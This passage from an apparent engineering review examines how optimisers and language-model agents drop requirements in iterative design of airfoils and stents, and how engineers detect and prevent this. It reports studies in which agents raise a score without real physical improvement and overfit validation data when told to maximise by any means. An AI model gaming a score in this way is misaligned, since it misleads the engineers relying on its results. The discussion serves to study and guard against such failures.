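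The system calculated the pitching moment but did not score it. The moment coefficient of NACA 4412 ranged from −0.246 to −0.360, and when explaining its choice, the system presented this as an advantage, "inherent pitch stability" that avoids large control movements. This is a mistake, because stability depends on how the moment changes as the nose rises. A steady nose-down moment is a load that the tail or a control surface has to balance. The values are more than twice the −0.11 that thin-airfoil theory gives about the quarter-chord point, so the system may have calculated them about a different point.

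The agents did better with manufacturability, even though the user had not mentioned it. The structural agent set minimum dimensions meant to keep the wing practical to make, such as 1 mm for its shell and 0.5 mm for its ribs. However, it did so only after the system had chosen the airfoil, so manufacturability did not affect that choice.

### Requirements lost between iterations

Agents also lose requirements in other kinds of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that stop enforcing an instruction such as "new only" partway through a task, because the instruction drops out of the text the model is working from or a later subgoal displaces it. According to *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), earlier studies found that models perform worse when requirements arrive over several turns, and that they lose constraints during long sequences of tool use. The airfoil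 project involved both long sequences of tool use and requirements that the manager added one at a time.

*Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, distinguishes constraints the model never took in from those it took in but something later displaced. The manager's camber limit fits the second case, because the design agent stayed within it with NACA 5412 and exceeded it only after the request for more lift.

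Reverting to the original limit of 9% resembles a fault reported in *StateWise* (2026), a study of training models to follow constraints that a user adds, changes and withdraws during a conversation. With Llama models, every supervised training method tested doubled the rate at which the model went back to a withdrawn constraint. Even training on single requests, where no constraints changed, raised that rate. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore make it more likely to follow ones that have been withdrawn.

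The case for using agents is strongest at the start of a project. From one sentence about L/D, the reviewing agent produced requirements for manufacture, off-design performance and high-speed flow, and an engineer could have corrected that list in minutes by adding the pitching moment. No conventional optimiser does anything similar. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which concerns software engineering, warns that agents cannot be relied on to apply unwritten professional knowledge, even when their training covers it. For example, when the reviewing agent assessed section 78, it worked out why the pitching moment mattered but left it out of its feedback.

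Such lapses do more harm as agents become better at optimising. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent adjusted about 1,650 values in the model of a magnesium stent and reduced the strain objective by a third within 15 simulations. An agent that capable can also move a design far from meeting a requirement that exists only in its conversation history. The requirements it names protect the design only if something outside the conversation enforces them, such as a constraint in the optimiser or a test for the requirement.

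## How engineers detect the loss during iterative design

A team can look for lost requirements while the search is still running. Engineers have five main checks: logging the quantities the score leaves out, sweeping conditions the optimiser did not sample, inspecting the geometry, rerunning the design in a more accurate model, and building and testing it. Logging takes almost no time and a physical test can take months, so a team would log every design but build only a few.

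### Logging the unscored quantities

At every iteration, the team records the quantities that the simulation calculates but the score does not include, along with simple measurements of the shape. In the invented log below, an optimiser shapes a wing section with a chord of 400 mm. The score is 0.6 × (L/D ÷ 200) + 0.4 × (maximum lift coefficient ÷ 1.6). The team knows that the aircraft's tail can balance a pitching moment coefficient down to −0.100 and that the workshop needs a trailing edge at least 1.0 mm thick, but it has not included either limit in the optimisation problem.

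| Iteration | L/D | Maximum lift coefficient | Score | Moment coefficient | Trailing edge (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.40 | 0.710 | −0.060 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 135 | 1.44 | 0.765 | −0.072 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 148 | 1.48 | 0.814 | −0.088 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 157 | 1.50 | 0.846 | −0.112 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 163 | 1.52 | 0.869 | −0.141 | 0.5 |

The score rises at each iteration by a smaller amount, as it would in a search that was working properly and nearly finished. Someone who read only the score column would accept iteration 5, which breaks both limits.

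A reviewer should stop the run after iteration 3. That design still meets both limits, but its moment coefficient is only 0.012 from the limit, and the last iteration used up 0.016. The extra nose-down moment for each 0.01 of score also rose from 0.0022 in the first step to 0.0033 in the second, and would reach 0.0126 by the final step. There was less warning at the trailing edge, which had 0.3 mm to spare after iteration 3 and had just lost 0.2 mm, but lost 0.4 mm in the next step. Projecting the last change forward is therefore only a rough guide, and it is safer to stop with some margin.

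The reviewer needs written limits before the run, because it is hard to reject a pitching moment of −0.112 after seeing the lift-to-drag ratio that came with it. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, the magnesium stent study, the team fixed its limits and tolerances before the language model's first call. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open, and it shortens as it expands. The team limited this shortening in millimetres rather than as a percentage, because making the stent longer lowers the percentage without improving the design. In early trials, two of the model's three answers had lengthened the stent.

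The same study contains a real log that resembles the invented one. The team ran Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, to lower the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. The team also measured the strain in the stent's bends, which was not part of Tosca's target. That strain was 10% below the original design's at the third simulation and never went lower, while the peak stress Tosca was targeting kept falling, to 39% below its starting value. Strain had concentrated in small patches that Tosca had to leave unchanged. The team notes that an expert with a different set-up might well have done better.

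Engineers can detect a gradual loss in anything that a program can calculate by logging it. Logging doesn't detect losses in requirements that aren't expressed as numbers, such as the behaviour of the plastic film on *Daedalus*, and any error in the simulation carries over into the log.

### Showing an agent more than the score

A language-model agent can use such a log during the search. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in simulated optical experiments. The tasks were shaping a laser beam, reconstructing an object's surface from patterns projected onto it, and interferometry, which takes measurements from the fringes that overlapping light waves produce. At each step, an agent chose or wrote an operation and received a score.

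Some agents also received residuals, numbers that each measure how far one physical condition is from being met. In beam shaping, for example, one condition is that light stays inside the intended region. Xu and colleagues separately compared each result with a reference that no agent received, such as the true surface. They counted a decision as a score increase without physical improvement if the score rose by more than its measurement tolerance but the true performance did not.

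| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid operation | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put an immediate rise in the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

The rates come from 7,486 decisions on 90 problems. In beam shaping, the score could rise while light moved outside the intended region, because the score did not fully count stray light. A residual made this omitted requirement visible to the agent again.

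Combining the violations into one total loses much of the benefit of reporting them separately. In a separate test, the rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the agent also received one total for all violations, and 2.3% when it received each residual separately. The agent can tell from a total that something is wrong, but not what to fix. In surface reconstruction, Xu and colleagues compared the agent's choice with five alternatives. Agents with only the score picked the best of the six 2% of the time, far less often than chance, while agents with residuals picked it 34% of the time.

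On 270 further problems, agents with residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases. Four other strategies did so in 33.9% to 60.1% of cases, including one that gave the agent meaningless numbers instead of residuals. In one group of interferometry problems, 12 of the 40 runs that reached the target later fell below it. Stronger conventional algorithms achieved slightly better true performance than agents with residuals.

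The low rates apply to requirements that somebody had already identified. Xu and colleagues knew which physical conditions mattered and wrote a residual for each.

### Sweeping conditions the optimiser did not sample

A sweep tests a design at speeds, angles and loads that were not scored. It would reveal the sharp dips in Drela's drag curves if the new points lay between the scored ones.

Some conditions are easy to overlook because they are fixed settings in the simulation. One is the turbulence of the oncoming air, which affects where the boundary layer becomes turbulent. Sharpe and Hansman trained NeuralFoil on a wide range of values for this setting, partly so that designers could avoid tuning a section to one transition point. Other settings have no counterpart in the product, such as the three artificial support points that held the stent in place in the stent model. Moving these points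 to another part of the stent lowered the strain in the worst bend by 10%, but lowered the 90th-percentile strain across all 60 bends by only 1.4%. An optimiser scored on the worst bend could therefore have tuned the design partly to the supports.

Testing every combination of operating conditions soon becomes impractical, since five conditions with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. For mechanism design, *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) suggests automated searches for cases within the intended operating range where the design fails, in effect using a second optimiser.

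Engineers can use sweeps to find designs tuned too narrowly to the scored conditions, but sweeps don't reveal problems with requirements that the calculated quantities don't reflect, such as ease of manufacture.

### Inspecting the geometry

A program can do part of the inspection. Sharpe and Hansman recommend requiring positive thickness everywhere, because both XFoil and NeuralFoil will analyse an outline whose upper and lower surfaces cross. Running such a section through the second program would produce another plausible set of numbers for an object that cannot exist. They also suggest a measure of waviness:

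$$w=\int_0^1\left[\left(\frac{d^2y_{\text{lower}}}{dx^2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d^2y_{\text{upper}}}{dx^2}\right)^2\right]dx$$

Here $y$ is the height of each surface and $x$ is the distance along the chord. For a ripple of fixed height, halving the wavelength multiplies its contribution by 16, so the measure responds strongly to fine bumps and only slightly to ordinary camber. Their rule of thumb is to allow at most four times the starting section's value.

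To find other faults, a person has to look at the design, or a language model has to be given images of it, as in ShapeBench's diagnostic suite. *Airfoil optimization using Design-by-Morphing with minimized design-space dimensionality* (2025) describes a search that returned a sharp, spear-shaped profile. XFoil had produced a solution for it, but the team judged the shape physically unrealistic and attributed the result to simplifications in XFoil. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra designed an electric helicopter that nobody could have steered, because the rods that should tilt the rotor blades were not connected to the part that moves them. The model had taken mass and operating time into account, but calculating these would not have revealed the missing connection.

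Inspection works poorly for quantities that people cannot judge by eye. The sections in iterations 3 and 4 of the invented log might look almost the same, but the tail can balance the pitching moment of only one of them.

### Rerunning the design in a more accurate model

A useful first step is to repeat the calculation in the same model with a new mesh. The stent team rebuilt four of its best designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, a change too small to matter. All four scored slightly worse, by at most 2% of the original stent's score, as one would expect if each had ranked highly partly by luck.

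The team then used an independent model as a held-out check, a test that plays no part in the search. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model and had a budget of 15 simulations, including one of the original. It tried to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 bends. Within small tolerances, the expanded stent had to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal. In the clean run, which carried nothing over from development, the agent lowered the 90th-percentile strain by 32%.

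These simulations covered only the expansion. Before expansion, a doctor crimps the stent, or squeezes it onto a balloon, which bends the metal the opposite way. A more detailed model simulates both steps and the resulting damage, but it took 39 hours for one of the agent's designs, compared with about two hours for the simpler model. The agent never had access to the detailed model, which the team used to check one design from an earlier development session.

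| Quantity | Earlier design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Objective, in the model used for the search | 25% lower |
| 90th percentile of strain after crimping and expansion | 14% lower |
| Strain in the worst bend | 24% lower |
| Damage at the most damaged spot | 63% lower |
| Metal past the damage threshold | 8.6% of the stent, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed for crimping | about 16% higher |

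The improvement persisted in a detailed model that the agent could not have exploited, so it was not merely an error in the simpler model. But the drop from 25% to 14% does not measure how much of the gain was false, because the detailed model adds crimping, uses a different magnesium alloy and treats stretching and squeezing differently. These differences might also have shrunk a sound improvement by a human engineer. Testing such an improvement in both models would help to separate their effect from that of a false gain. Luck probably explains little of the drop, because the scores changed little when the team rebuilt the designs.

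The score did not include the losses in the last two rows. The objective covered only the most strained bends, and as the agent spread the strain more evenly, more of the metal passed the damage threshold. Neighbouring bends also touched when the stent was fully crimped. Logging could not have revealed the higher crimping force, because the first model had no crimping step. The rerun revealed it only because the second model happened to include one.

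The paper describes further limits on the result. Only one language model worked on the stent, in two runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. A person had to define which features the agent could change, and someone must do this again for every new part. The original stent was an openly published research design, which may have been easier to improve than a good commercial one. The team also acknowledges that checking one design cannot show that the gains hold in general. The winning design from the clean run has not been checked with the detailed model, and its inner diameter is only 0.003 mm inside the limit, which is less than the variation introduced by rebuilding a design.

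### Building and testing

A physical test can expose errors that every simulation shares. In 2013, GE and the design website GrabCAD received nearly 700 entries in a public contest to redesign a jet-engine bracket. GE printed the ten finalists in a titanium alloy and pulled each with a force of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds. Nine survived and went on to a twisting test. The organisers congratulated the winners on passing the load cases in simulation, and separately congratulated those who had passed the physical test.

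The gap can be much larger. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment with Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward for training a robot. When Eureka used only simulation, without random variation in the simulated conditions or an instruction about safety, a four-legged robot trained with its reward did not walk at all in reality.

Simulated rankings sometimes match physical tests. In *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations*, Unjhawala, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) optimised the wheels and steering of a small rover over 3,000 simulated drives, using a weighted score for speed, steering accuracy and power. In a preliminary test in which the real rover pulled a load, wheels with better scores also performed better. This result supports the simulation's predictions about grip, but provides little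 evidence about steering accuracy or wear.

Building a part also reveals requirements that nobody wrote down. A builder who covered the optimised *Daedalus* section with film would have found the bubble at once. Tests still miss problems that arise only outside the test conditions. For example, a bracket that survives one strong pull may crack after months of vibration.

### How a held-out check wears out

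Suppose a team scores drag at six lift coefficients, holds back a seventh as a check, and finds that drag there is too high. If the team adds the seventh to the score and reruns the search, drag there will improve, perhaps because the optimiser has added another bump. The seventh point can no longer show whether the section works between the scored points, so the team needs an eighth. A check also becomes less independent, though more slowly, if an engineer reads its result after each run and edits the optimisation problem until the design passes.

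Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading a reused check can become. They generated 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, so no rule could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and a held-out set, then combined the best 500 into a prediction rule. The rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets but did no better than chance on fresh data. It scored well on the held-out set because the analyst had chosen its variables partly for accidental patterns in that set.

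The damage depends on how much information the check returns. After $k$ yes-or-no answers, an otherwise fixed search can have reached at most $2^k$ different designs. If the check has probability $\beta$ of wrongly passing each one, the chance that it wrongly passes the design the search reaches is at most $2^k\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.001, this chance is at most 3.2% after five answers. After ten, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the chance.

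This is a worst case, and searches often do much better. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let language-model agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. The agents repeatedly received scores on a validation set, and performance on separate held-out data improved along with those scores. Telling them only whether each model beat the previous best worked just as well. The agents overfitted when they were given the validation data itself and told to maximise the score by any means. In that setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

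Evidence from machine learning also suggests that a search does not always overfit the score it optimises. *AIRA_2* (2026) found that test performance kept improving during long searches, even when the agent chose its final model using the same data that had guided its search. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of searches for model settings.

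Engineers can take only limited comfort from this, because their checks usually contain far fewer cases. For an agent that learns only whether each submission is an improvement, Bertran and colleagues bound the error of the reported accuracy after $j$ improvements in $T$ submissions by

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of test examples, $N_j$ counts the possible histories of answers and $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of error. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and 95% confidence over seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 20 test conditions in place of the 5,000 examples, even the first bound would be about 38 points. The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample, whereas engineers usually choose their test conditions deliberately.

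Checks may lose effectiveness faster when the optimiser is stronger. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, concludes from experiments with coding agents that no fixed reward stays effective as the agents become more capable, so the checks have to develop with them. Xu and colleagues kept their final check effective by giving the agents the residuals but withholding the reference. A design team can similarly feed its log back into the search and reserve a separate test for the end.

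### Requirements that nobody has thought of

Engineers have to choose which quantities to log, what range to sweep, which physics to include in the detailed model and which loads to apply on the test rig. A requirement that nobody has thought of can be missing from all of these checks, so a design that passes every one may still fail in use.

An expert can notice a missing requirement without a complete list, because seeing a shape can bring an unwritten requirement to mind, as it did with the film on *Daedalus*. This works best for faults that are visible and familiar. In the clean stent run, the agent's final corrections were mostly bumps 0.01 to 0.02 mm high, which a reviewer would be unlikely to notice in a drawing of the whole stent. An optimiser can also produce shapes unlike any the reviewer has seen, and a cautious expert may reject a real improvement because it looks odd. Reviewers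 may also notice a problem and not act on it, as happened when NACA 9512 was approved in Kumar and Karniadakis's project.

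## How engineers prevent the loss

Checks only help if somebody acts on them, but engineers can also set up the search so that it is less likely to produce an unusable design. The methods differ mainly in what the engineer has to know beforehand, and most of them reduce performance somewhat.

| Method | What the engineer must know beforehand | What it may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The quantity and an acceptable limit | Good designs just outside the limit |
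| Penalty | The same, and roughly how much the score gains from breaking the limit | Little, if the penalty is the right size |
| Multi-point or robust optimisation | The range of operating conditions | Peak performance at any one condition |
| Whole-aircraft objective | How the part affects the whole product | Performance of the part on its own |
| Restricted shapes | Which changes are safe | Better designs outside the permitted family |
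| Pareto front | Which quantities matter, but not their weights | Computing time |
| Several candidates kept open | That requirements may change | Work on designs the team later drops |
| A good-enough target | How much performance the product needs | Any performance beyond that |

### Hard constraints

The epsilon-constraint method uses hard constraints to handle several objectives at once. The engineer chooses one quantity to optimise and sets a minimum for each of the others:

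$$\max_x\; f_1(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(x)\ge\varepsilon_i,\qquad i=2,\dots,n$$

The engineer then needs limits instead of weights. Limits are often easier to justify, because the size of the tail determines how much pitching moment it can balance, but no physical fact determines that moment should have a weight of 0.2. The method can also reach designs in the hollow of a non-convex front. Airfoil R scored 0.45 on both efficiency and moment and lost under every set of weights, but it wins if the engineer requires a moment score of at least 0.4.

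If the limits are too strict, no design meets them all. Engineers can try different limits to see the alternatives, but the number of searches grows quickly with each bounded quantity. Trying every combination of ten levels for three quantities would take 1,000 searches.

An invented example shows what a limit does. Let $m$ be the size of a section's nose-down moment coefficient, and suppose that the best lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) available at each $m$ is

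$$F(m)=80+1000m-2500m^2$$

L/D rises from 124 at $m=0.05$ to a peak of 180 at $m=0.20$. If the tail can balance a moment of at most 0.10, the best usable section has a moment of exactly 0.10 and an L/D of 155.

### Penalties that are too small

Evolutionary and particle swarm methods usually have no built-in way to handle constraints, so engineers subtract a penalty from the score instead. In the example, the optimiser would maximise

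$$U(m)=F(m)-\mu\,\max(0,\;m-0.10)$$

where $\mu$ is the penalty per unit of excess moment. The result depends on the size of $\mu$.

| Penalty rate μ | Moment of the winning section | L/D | Points deducted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 176 | 12 | 164 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 164 | 8 | 156 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 155 | 0 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 155 | 0 | 155 |

At a penalty rate of 200, the winning section exceeds the limit by 60%. It loses 12 points to the penalty but has 21 more points of L/D than the best usable section, so it still scores 9 points higher.

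Many engineers prefer a squared penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(m-0.10)^2$ on any excess because it has no sudden change of slope at the limit. However, a very small violation then incurs almost no penalty. In the example the excess is $500/(5000+\mu)$, which never reaches zero. It is 0.01 when $\mu$ is 45,000 and still 0.001 when $\mu$ is 495,000. A very large $\mu$ also makes the problem harder for gradient methods, so engineers often start with a small $\mu$ and raise it in stages.

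In *Low-Speed Airfoil Optimization for Improved Off-Design Performance*, Pangas and Gamboa (2025) describe a penalty that weakens during the search instead of growing. They measured each violation as a fraction of its limit and multiplied it by a factor that fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. Exceeding a limit by 10% would carry a penalty of 0.01 at the start and 0.00001 at the end, while the searches improved the whole objective by between 0.03 and 0.07. As described, violations were barely penalised by the end. But the finished sections kept their original thickness of 9%, so the description may contain an error.

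### The multiplier as a price

The table's threshold of 500 is the Lagrange multiplier of the moment limit. To find it, combine the objective and the limit in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(m,\lambda)=F(m)-\lambda\,(m-0.10)$$

At the best permitted design, the derivative with respect to $m$ is zero, so $\lambda=1000-5000m$. With $m=0.10$, $\lambda$ is 500, or 5 points of L/D for each 0.01 of moment.

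The multiplier is the rate at which the best L/D falls as engineers tighten the pitching-moment limit. Moving the limit from 0.10 to 0.09 lowers the best L/D by 5.25 points, and moving it to 0.11 raises it by 4.75. This rate applies only near the current limit. If the tail could balance a moment of 0.25, the limit would not rule out any better design, and the multiplier would be zero.

A penalty proportional to the amount by which a design exceeds a limit works only if the penalty rate is at least as high as the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the score would improve if the limit were relaxed. The engineer doesn't know the multiplier before the search, so penalties are often too small. A solver that treats the limit as a constraint calculates the multiplier along with the design.

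A weight and a constraint's multiplier are both exchange rates, but the designer has to choose the weight before seeing any results, while the search calculates the multiplier. The engineer can then use the multiplier to reconsider the limit. If allowing another 0.01 of pitching moment would raise L/D by about 5 points, a slightly longer tail may justify its added mass.

In the drag problem that Li and colleagues studied, each section had to produce a minimum lift coefficient $c_l$ at every scored speed. At speed $i$, with weight $w_i$, drag coefficient $c_d$ and angle of attack $\alpha_i$, the multiplier on the lift requirement is

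$$\lambda_i=w_i\,\frac{\partial c_d/\partial\alpha_i}{\partial c_l/\partial\alpha_i}$$

Tilting the section up slightly increases both lift and drag. The score penalty per unit of extra lift is the increase in drag divided by the increase in lift, multiplied by drag's weight in the score. This penalty is positive throughout the range considered, so the best section produces no more than the minimum lift required.

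### Scoring infeasible designs as zero

Giving every infeasible design a score of zero removes the need to choose a penalty. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, use this rule in a benchmark that tests language-model agents on professional engineering software. For tasks that ask the agent to optimise a design $y$, the score is

$$Q(y)=\begin{cases}q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ meets every constraint}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

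where $q$ measures quality from 0 to 1. Seven models attempted 33 such tasks, for a total of 231 runs. Of these, 169 scored zero, 53 received partial credit and 9 received full marks. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the zeros to infeasible designs, though on some tasks a feasible design that was no better than the starting one also scored zero.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to shape a surface that covered at least 98% of a test grid. Its surface covered 94.75% and scored zero, the same as if it had submitted nothing. Under this rule, higher quality cannot make up for a violated constraint. But 94.75% and 50% coverage both score zero, so a search guided only by the score would have no indication of which way to move. This did not affect the agents in EngiWorld, because the program that checks the constraints runs only after an agent has finished.

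A graded penalty restores the search's ability to rank infeasible surfaces by how close they are to feasible. If an infeasible surface scores −0.1 for each percentage point of missing coverage, the two surfaces score −0.325 and −4.8, and both still rank below every feasible surface. Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a rule of this kind for evolutionary methods in 2000. Any feasible design ranks above any infeasible one, feasible designs are ranked by the objective, and infeasible ones are ranked by their total violation. With several constraints, the engineer still has to decide how to add a shortfall in coverage to, say, an excess of weight.

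Strict rules also make a poorly chosen requirement more harmful. EngiWorld has tasks that pass a design through several programs, and an agent fails the whole task if it misses any criterion. One agent failed because its log of the programs it had used was 478 bytes long and the minimum was 500. Another had to pull on a part with a force of 1 kN and applied an equivalent pressure to the end face instead. It failed because the task required the load to be entered as a force or a displacement.

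### Covering a range of conditions

Constraints on moment and thickness don't stop an optimiser from tuning a section to the scored speeds. Drela's remedy was to add operating points as the number of design variables grows, which can take a lot of computation. Other methods are meant to give the same protection with fewer points.

Buckley, Zhou and Zingg (2010), in *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements*, separated the conditions in which an airfoil should perform as well as possible from those in which it only has to meet a limit. An automated procedure sets the weights on the second group so that these conditions influence the search only as much as needed to meet the limits. The team used both this procedure and a solver that handled the limits as explicit constraints to design an airfoil for a hypothetical aircraft with 18 operating points. In both methods,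 the program works out the weights from limits the engineer supplies.

The method that Li and colleagues used to reduce drag evenly is called profile optimisation. If $D_k$ is the current section, each step solves an approximate version of

$$\min_{D,\,\gamma}\;\gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_d(D,M_i)\le\gamma\,c_d(D_k,M_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,r$$

while keeping the required lift. A value of $\gamma=0.95$ means that drag falls by at least 5% at each of the $r$ speeds $M_i$. Sections with drag coefficients of 0.010 and 0.020 at two speeds would therefore have to reach 0.0095 and 0.0190. The targets are then reset from the new section. The resetting matters, because Li and colleagues showed that minimising the worst drag with fixed weights can tune a section to the scored speeds just as a weighted average does.

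Profile optimisation produced nearly the same aerofoil section with three, four or eight speeds, although a theorem requires 21 if the weights are fixed. It cut average drag less than ordinary optimisation did, because it stops when it can find no small change that reduces drag at every scored speed, even if a larger change would.

Another method in the same comparison, by Huyse and Lewis, randomly changed the four scored speeds between steps, so the optimiser could not tune the section to fixed speeds. It cut drag by 82.6% overall, compared with 81.1% for ordinary optimisation, and by at least 49.6% at each of the 24 speeds checked. In this test, avoiding narrow tuning did not reduce average performance. The test covered one starting section in a simulation without friction, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

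### Scoring the whole aircraft

A designer can avoid inventing weights for lift and drag by calculating how they affect the finished aircraft. Pangas and Gamboa did this for the 2022 Air Cargo Challenge, a student competition for radio-controlled aircraft. Each aircraft had to take off within 60 metres with as much payload as possible, climb as close as possible to 100 metres in 60 seconds, and then fly as far as it could in 120 seconds. The score combined the three results equally, each as a fraction of the best result in the competition.

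For each candidate section, the program calculated lift and drag in XFoil, converted them to values for the whole aircraft, and estimated the payload, climb and distance. It then minimised

$$f=a\,\frac{1000}{\text{Score}}+R+\delta$$

where $R$ is a weighted average of conventional measures of lift and drag around the expected flight conditions, $\delta$ is the penalty for invalid shapes and broken limits, and $a$ sets the importance of the competition score.

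| Section | Camber | Extra payload (N) | Estimated competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.36% | 0 | 854.3 |
| Optimised, a = 0.5 | 2.91% | 0.79 | 861.3 |
| Optimised, a = 1 | 3.06% | 1.20 | 865.2 |
| Optimised, a = 2 | 3.32% | 1.50 | 868.1 |

The aircraft carried between 4.5% and 8.5% more payload and flew slightly less far. It climbed more slowly but still earned the full climb score. Extra climbing ability earned no more points, so it made sense to give some up for payload. A designer who scored only the section might have kept giving up payload to climb faster.

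The method needs a model of the whole aircraft, and in this case it also needed the best results from the competition. Pangas and Gamboa used the published results, but a team designing before the event would have to guess them. A different guess would change how much payload is worth a given loss of distance.

Pangas and Gamboa's objective still left out the range between the take-off run and maximum lift, where they found that performance got worse. The pitching moment appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, and the aircraft model includes the tail's drag but no tail load. Thin-airfoil theory suggests that the extra camber made the moment coefficient more negative, from about −0.07 to −0.10 in the most cambered section with the flap straight. If the tail is three chords behind the wing and the lift coefficient is 1, balancing the difference takes a downward tail force of about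 1% of the lift. That loss is small, but the objective did not count it, and the upper limit on camber was the main protection against a larger one.

### Limiting the shapes the optimiser can produce

An engineer can also prevent harmful changes by leaving them out of the design variables. Wang, Carrese and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Parameterisation via a Structural Modal Basis for Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation*, do this by imagining that the surface is an elastic structure. They clamp the parts that must not move and calculate the patterns in which the rest would naturally vibrate:

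$$K\phi_i=\omega_i^2M\phi_i,\qquad C\phi_i=0,\qquad x(a)=x_0+\sum_{i=1}^{s}a_i\phi_i$$

Here $K$ and $M$ describe the stiffness and mass of the imaginary structure, $\phi_i$ is a vibration pattern, $\omega_i$ is its frequency, and $C\phi_i=0$ means that the clamped parts stay still. The optimiser starts from shape $x_0$ and changes only the amounts $a_i$ of a few chosen patterns. The clamped parts therefore cannot move, whatever the score. Low-frequency patterns are also smooth, which rules out small bumps like those in Drela's experiments.

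The imaginary structure doesn't have to resemble the real one. Engineers can stiffen a region or attach an imaginary weight until the patterns look useful, and they can inspect every pattern before the search begins.

Wang and colleagues used the method late in the development of an uncrewed combat aircraft, after a shift in its centre of gravity had threatened its stability. Large changes were no longer practical, so they reshaped the nose using three patterns, keeping the rear of the nose fixed where it joined the body. The new nose reduced the elevator deflection needed for trim by about half a degree on average and changed drag by less than 1%.

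A smaller test shows what such a restriction excludes. The team generated curves for the upward bend of a wing and counted how many each method could reproduce to within 1%. Of 1,000 plausible curves, which never sagged, two vibration patterns reproduced 196 and two ordinary controls reproduced 14. Of 10,000 arbitrary curves, the two patterns reproduced only 13. The restriction works well if the best design resembles what the engineer expects, but the optimiser will miss good designs that the engineer didn't expect.

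Some requirements don't fit this method. Clamping cannot keep a duct out of a space reserved for other equipment, so the engineer has to add an ordinary constraint or afterwards reject the designs that enter that space. Sharp corners need many patterns, and if the engine diameter changes, the engineer has to rebuild the imaginary structure.

Engineers cannot easily tell how much performance they lose by restricting an optimiser unless they also search the designs they excluded. In the stent study in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, a language-model agent could change only listed features, within ranges and rules that kept every design buildable. At the end of a session, it reported the changes it would have made if these limits had allowed them. The report gives a partial indication of what the limits ruled out, and an engineer can decide whether any of the changes are safe enough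 to allow next time.

### Keeping several designs

With a Pareto front, the engineer doesn't have to set weights before the search and can use unwritten knowledge when choosing from the results. Wang and colleagues chose an engine intake for the combat aircraft this way. Their two objectives were to preserve air pressure at the engine and reduce the load on the duct. The chosen intake improved pressure recovery by about 12% and lowered the pressure loss through the system by about 7%, while staying clear of the spaces reserved for other equipment.

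The front covers only the quantities and conditions included in the search. Here, the search included three of the twelve flight conditions the team had used to assess the original intake. A quantity left out of the search can get worse, as it can under a weighted score. The person choosing a design may notice, but only if some designs on the front avoid the problem.

In set-based design, engineers develop several different candidates in parallel and drop one only when they learn that it cannot meet a requirement. *The Second Toyota Paradox* (Ward, Liker and colleagues, 1995) describes the practice at Toyota, which delayed decisions and built many prototypes yet developed cars quickly.

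Suppose three requirements will emerge late in a project, and each has a 30% chance of ruling out any given design. A single design has a $0.7^3$, or 34%, chance of surviving all three. If the team develops five designs that fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 88%. The team doesn't need to know the requirements in advance, but it has to pay to develop four designs it won't use.

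The candidates have to be different for this to work. The five highest-scoring sections from one search would probably share the same weaknesses. Running several optimisers on the same problem may not help either. Four of the optimisers that Fazliani and colleagues tried on the *Daedalus* problem converged on the same section. A team would do better to start from different concepts, such as a reflexed section and one loaded toward the rear.

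### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. In the invented example, suppose the aircraft needs an L/D of 150 and the search starts from a section with a moment of 0.05. If the search stops when it reaches the target, the moment will be about 0.09, which the tail can balance even though the score does not include the moment. Continuing to the peak would raise L/D to 180 and the moment to 0.20.

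This protection depends partly on luck, because the section would still be unusable if the tail could balance only 0.08. But a smaller change is less likely to violate a requirement the engineer doesn't know about, and the engineer has to know only how much performance the product needs. The drawback is giving up extra performance, which could be worth a lot in a competition aircraft but nothing in a part that already meets its specification.

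Li and colleagues included a similar preference in profile optimisation. At each step, the method makes the smallest change in shape that achieves a set percentage reduction in drag. They reasoned that designers have less confidence in predictions for a section very different from the original.

### Turning a request into tests

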